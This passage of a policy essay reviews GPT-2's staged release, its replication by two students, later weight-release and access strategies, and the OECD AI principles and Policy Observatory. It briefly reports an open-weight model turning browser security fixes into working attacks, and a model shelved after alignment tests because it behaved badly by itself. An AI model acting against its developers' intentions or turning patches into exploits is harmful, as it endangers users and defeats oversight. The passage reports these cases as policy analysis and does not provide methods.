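Staging a release can keep a capability from the public only until someone else builds and publishes an equivalent. In February 2019, OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. By August 20, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, but none had published a full-size version.

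Within days, Cohen and another Brown master's student, Aaron Gokaslan, published a replica. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although neither student had worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Their post mentions the August 20 release, and MIT Technology Review had quoted Cohen about the replica by August 29. OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model like this from the public for about six months rather than nine.

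Earlier partial releases had made the students' work easier. They adapted code from Grover, whose developers had also been cautious about publishing, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with the smaller models. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions, while OpenAI was struggling to find out who was replicating its model. The two sides eventually got in touch, since Solaiman and colleagues thank both students for comments on a draft.

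OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for more than two months after the students made an equivalent model freely available in late August. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since then, and explained that it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test case. By then the delay was useful only as a demonstration. The students' release was also a rough test of OpenAI's original fear of misuse, and by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of any. This suggests that publishing everything in February would not have caused an immediate flood of fake news, although the period was short and skilled users are hard to detect.

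Developers who withhold weights today get a similar amount of time before open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

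Two students with $50,000 of computing could not match today's leading models, but large companies can, and some of them publish their models' weights. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab that tests a model privately before selling access to it therefore has more time than these figures suggest.

The value of a six-month delay depends on how people use it. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that the public would learn to be more skeptical of what it read, which is a slow and uncertain process. Software companies can fix a known flaw much faster, but even they may be too slow. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A developer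 who withholds a stronger model gives browser makers time to speed up their updates, but this helps users only if the browser makers do so.

### Delaying weights, limiting users and cancelling a release

In 2020, after GPT-2's release, NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, began requiring authors to address their work's impact on society and disclose financial conflicts of interest. VentureBeat mentions this requirement alongside GPT-2 but doesn't claim that one led to the other. The requirement was less demanding than OpenAI's staged release, since researchers can write an impact statement and publish everything the same day.

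Developers can still delay the release of a model's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by November 4. Moonshot met the deadline. Twelve days is too short for the kind of surveys and partner research that OpenAI arranged for GPT-2. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back or see how people use them.

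OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently. In June 2020 it began selling access through an interface and kept the weights private, which counts against the idea that its first method would become fixed practice. Customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's output back, so the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. But Solaiman and colleagues had warned that easy-to-use interfaces could help unskilled people do harm. An interface also brings in money and makes a model harder to copy, so outsiders can't easily tell safety reasons from commercial ones. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites the journalist Karen Hao's argument that unenforceable ethical statements mask departures from earlier commitments to openness.

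Developers can also restrict who gets access to a model. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, did this in 2026 through Project Glasswing for models with strong cyber abilities. Restricting access can let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's partners had used the withheld versions of GPT-2 under similar restrictions, but this similarity doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI.

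With GPT-2, OpenAI had worried about what people would do with the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves badly by itself can cause trouble even for careful users, so delaying its release or limiting its customers would not fix the problem. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release did not prevent other developers from releasing models with the same faults.

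## The OECD AI Policy Observatory: coordination between governments

Newman's third case is an attempt to get many governments to work from the same AI principles. Unlike OpenAI, which could decide only about its own models, governments can make rules for every developer in their territory. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum where mostly wealthy countries, now 38 of them, compare policies and agree on common standards. In May 2019 it adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. In February 2020 it launched the AI Policy Observatory, a website backed by OECD staff and outside experts, to help countries apply the principles.

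### What the governments agreed to

All 36 OECD members at the time signed the AI principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Wright's summary of Newman's report includes Africa among the signatories' regions, but none of the original 42 countries was African, though Egypt joined later.

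The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Newman's summary calls it "a legal recommendation", which is easy to misread as meaning that it is binding. The OECD expects the governments that sign it, called adherents, to do their best to carry it out. There is no fine for ignoring the principles, though a government that does so risks some embarrassment in front of the others.

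The first half of the text sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge its results.
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
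- The people who build and run them should be accountable for how they work.

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, develop data and computing infrastructure for AI, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for changes in the labor market, and cooperate with other countries.

### From an expert group to the G20

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group. Its 50 or more members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on May 22. A year is quick for 42 governments to reach an agreement, and the lack of penalties probably helped.

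In June the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a matching set of principles at their summit in Osaka. This extended the principles' reach a good deal, because the G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had signed the OECD version. VentureBeat reports Newman's finding that the G20 would not have passed the principles without Japan's leadership. This is plausible, since Japan hosted the summit and a host has a lot of influence over the agenda, but nobody can test it.

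Newman draws three lessons from the OECD's work, according to *Operationalising AI ethics*. An initiative like this needs several governments willing to champion it for years, expert groups from many sectors to shape its agenda, and a serious effort to reach partners elsewhere. Japan is a good example of a long-term champion. While leading the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which gave the OECD new work. But the G7 and G20 presidencies change every year, so a project that relies on them can stall when the next host has other priorities.

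### The Observatory's working parts

Newman describes four functions of the Observatory: publishing practical guidance, keeping a live database of national policies, measuring AI development, and bringing governments together with companies, researchers and civil society.

The guidance includes a framework for classifying AI systems, so that officials can treat a translation program differently from one that diagnoses disease. By early 2024, when the OECD (2024) reviewed the principles' first five years, it also had a catalogue of more than 700 tools for making AI trustworthy. In 2026 it added an AI Policy Toolkit for governments. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes how the OECD designed the toolkit with officials at workshops in Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, though the OECD did not formally test the whole toolkit before releasing it.

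Twice a year, the OECD invites an official in each participating country to fill in a structured survey for the database. The official describes new policies, their budgets and the groups they are meant to help. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Its replacement, the Policy Navigator, covers more than 1,300 from over 80 jurisdictions and international organizations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

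The OECD also publishes figures on AI research, investment, jobs, skills and patents. A separate monitor tracks harmful incidents through news reports, because many are never disclosed. Relying on news reports probably makes countries with a large and free press look worse than others. According to the OECD (2026), an index has combined many of its figures since February 2026 to measure each country's AI capabilities and its progress in implementing the principles.

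The meetings take place mainly through a network that in 2024 had more than 400 experts, working in six groups that met every month or two. Newman later joined this network. Her OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*, lists her as a member of the expert groups on AI incidents and on risk and accountability. Her membership is a reason to treat her later statements about the OECD as those of a participant, though it doesn't affect her 2020 report.

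In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France founded in 2020 to run research and pilot projects. The combined body has 46 member countries, including India, Senegal and Serbia, which are not in the OECD.

### One principle, from the text to Canada

In its 2019 text, the OECD asked those who build and run AI to "apply a systematic risk management approach" at every stage of a system's life, but did not specify one. In 2023 it published guidance, *Advancing Accountability in AI*, which compares existing standards and frameworks for finding, assessing and treating risks.

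Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to approve a benefit claim. The OECD's review lists this rule among the ways countries have implemented the principle.

There can be several gaps between a principle's text, the guidance on it, and national rules. The Canadian rule covers only federal institutions, whereas the principle is addressed to everyone who builds or runs AI. Listing a policy under a principle also doesn't show that the principle caused it. The review's examples for the transparency principle include a law France passed in 2016, three years before the principles existed. Other examples were not yet law, such as Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

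Even a real rule may have little effect, and a database entry can list a policy's budget and intended beneficiaries without showing whether the government spent the money, punished violations or helped anyone. To judge the Canadian rule, we would need to know how often institutions skipped the assessment and how many systems they changed because of it. The review found that mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies were "still rare".

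Outside users have noticed gaps too. Oxera (2026), a consultancy that maps AI policies, took most of its data from the Navigator but had to add missing policies. More seriously, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that inventories like the Navigator, which has profiles of 89 states, often don't record which duties a policy imposes, on whom, or with what legal force.

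### How much the principles have changed national policy

The OECD concluded in 2024 that adherents were implementing the principles. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 adherents had one. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that theirs drew on the principles. This is some evidence of influence, though many governments would surely have written AI strategies anyway once the technology became important.

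The review also relied on governments' accounts of themselves. It reports that "most Adherents" saw benefits from signing, but one of its charts is based on answers from 17 governments and another on answers from only seven, out of 46 adherents at the time, so "most" probably means most of those that replied. Governments said their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures, the problem Newman had described four years earlier. Several also thought that the principles were not enough without regulation.

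Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 jurisdictions with no leading AI developer of their own, including the European Union, handle risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. The study did not measure the OECD's influence, but its results are what we would expect if international texts had spread a common vocabulary more successfully than duties.

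The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. The new version covers misinformation and deliberate misuse, and calls for ways to override, repair or shut down AI systems that behave dangerously. It also moves risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because the OECD had concluded that risk management applies to all the other principles. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at the time, including the EU. According to Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, Saudi Arabia has since become one of ten non-member states to sign, for a total of 49 adherents.

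The revised text requires another review within five years, but only one every ten years after that. Ten years is a long gap given how quickly AI changes. By the first review, after five years, the OECD had already had to rewrite its definition of an AI system to cover programs such as ChatGPT.

### The OECD's definition in European law

That definition is a good test of Newman's lock-in argument. The OECD now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A law's definition determines which products the law covers. For example, this one covers a program that has learned from past loans to score new applicants, but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column, because the spreadsheet doesn't infer anything.

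According to the OECD, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted its updated definition. The Act's wording supports this. Article 3 repeats the core of the OECD's sentence almost exactly, though it mentions autonomy and adaptiveness earlier.

The EU's use of the OECD definition is the strongest evidence of regulatory lock-in from the OECD case, although European legislators did not keep the 2019 wording. They returned to the OECD and copied a version it had revised in November 2023, only months before the Act became law. The OECD had added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covered generative AI. It had also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly to match other international processes, so the OECD was borrowing as well. The current wording should be harder to change, because the OECD can still revise its own text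 at a meeting of ministers, but the EU would have to amend a law to keep up.

The definition also determines only what the Act covers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, and Schwab and colleagues trace the legal category of "general-purpose AI" to the Act itself.

### Asking companies to report

The Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organizations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting voluntary questionnaire, launched in February 2025, covers matters such as risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

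Organizations submitted 25 reports under the first version in 2025, and the total was still 25 on May 4, 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version 2.0, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. More than 50 organizations promised to complete it, including Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. In *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) analyze the 31 reports submitted between June and September. That was fewer than promised, but more than the first version had received in over a year.

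The new questions make it easier to compare companies. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organizations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of these have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because the organizations described their own practices and took part voluntarily, and a company with no safeguards for its agents has little reason to fill in the form.

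Ségerie and Salter (2026) argue in *Bridging frameworks* that the questionnaire complements European law. It is voluntary, but its answers are public, so regulators, researchers and competitors can all read them. A comparison by the French center CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the rules at least partly. A company that already complies with EU law could therefore reuse much of its paperwork but would still have new work to do.

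### "AI nationalism"

In her summary, Newman suggests that the OECD's work is a "potential counterpoint to 'AI nationalism'", a term that usually means governments treating AI as a national asset and competing to control it. The Observatory makes cooperation easier because an official drafting a rule can look up what dozens of other countries have done and borrow a definition that their laws already use. Companies that sell abroad then face fewer conflicting requirements.

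But nothing in the principles discourages rivalry. The first recommendation to governments is to invest in AI research, and the 2024 review found that research and workforce skills were among the main priorities of national strategies. A government could fund both to beat other countries and still report them to the OECD as implementing the principles.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, explain why wider agreements tend to be shallow. The United States and China both regard AI as essential to their security and economic strength, so the deepest cooperation happens among existing allies, and larger groups have less common ground. The G20 principles fit this pattern, since both countries could accept them in 2019 without giving anything up. Kerry and colleagues still favor cooperation, through many overlapping forums rather than one world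 regulator, partly because some forums can fail while the others keep working. On that view, the OECD is useful even though it can't restrain the two strongest AI powers.

The Observatory may serve some countries better than others. In *Foundations for the future* (2021), Stix warns that institutions set up to coordinate their members amplify the interests those members share, with results that may not suit others. The founders also gain an advantage by setting the initial direction. According to Wright, Newman made the related point that countries will not all apply the principles in the same way because they differ in culture, infrastructure and wealth. A ministry without engineers, for example, can require companies to assess their risks but cannot tell whether an assessment is any good. Some adherents told the OECD in 2024 that they lacked the money or technical knowledge to put the principles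 into practice.

The regional workshops for the AI Policy Toolkit were a sensible response to this, although they began six years after the principles were adopted. Officials from poorer countries helped shape the advice on applying the principles, but the OECD's Council, which represents its members, still decides their content.
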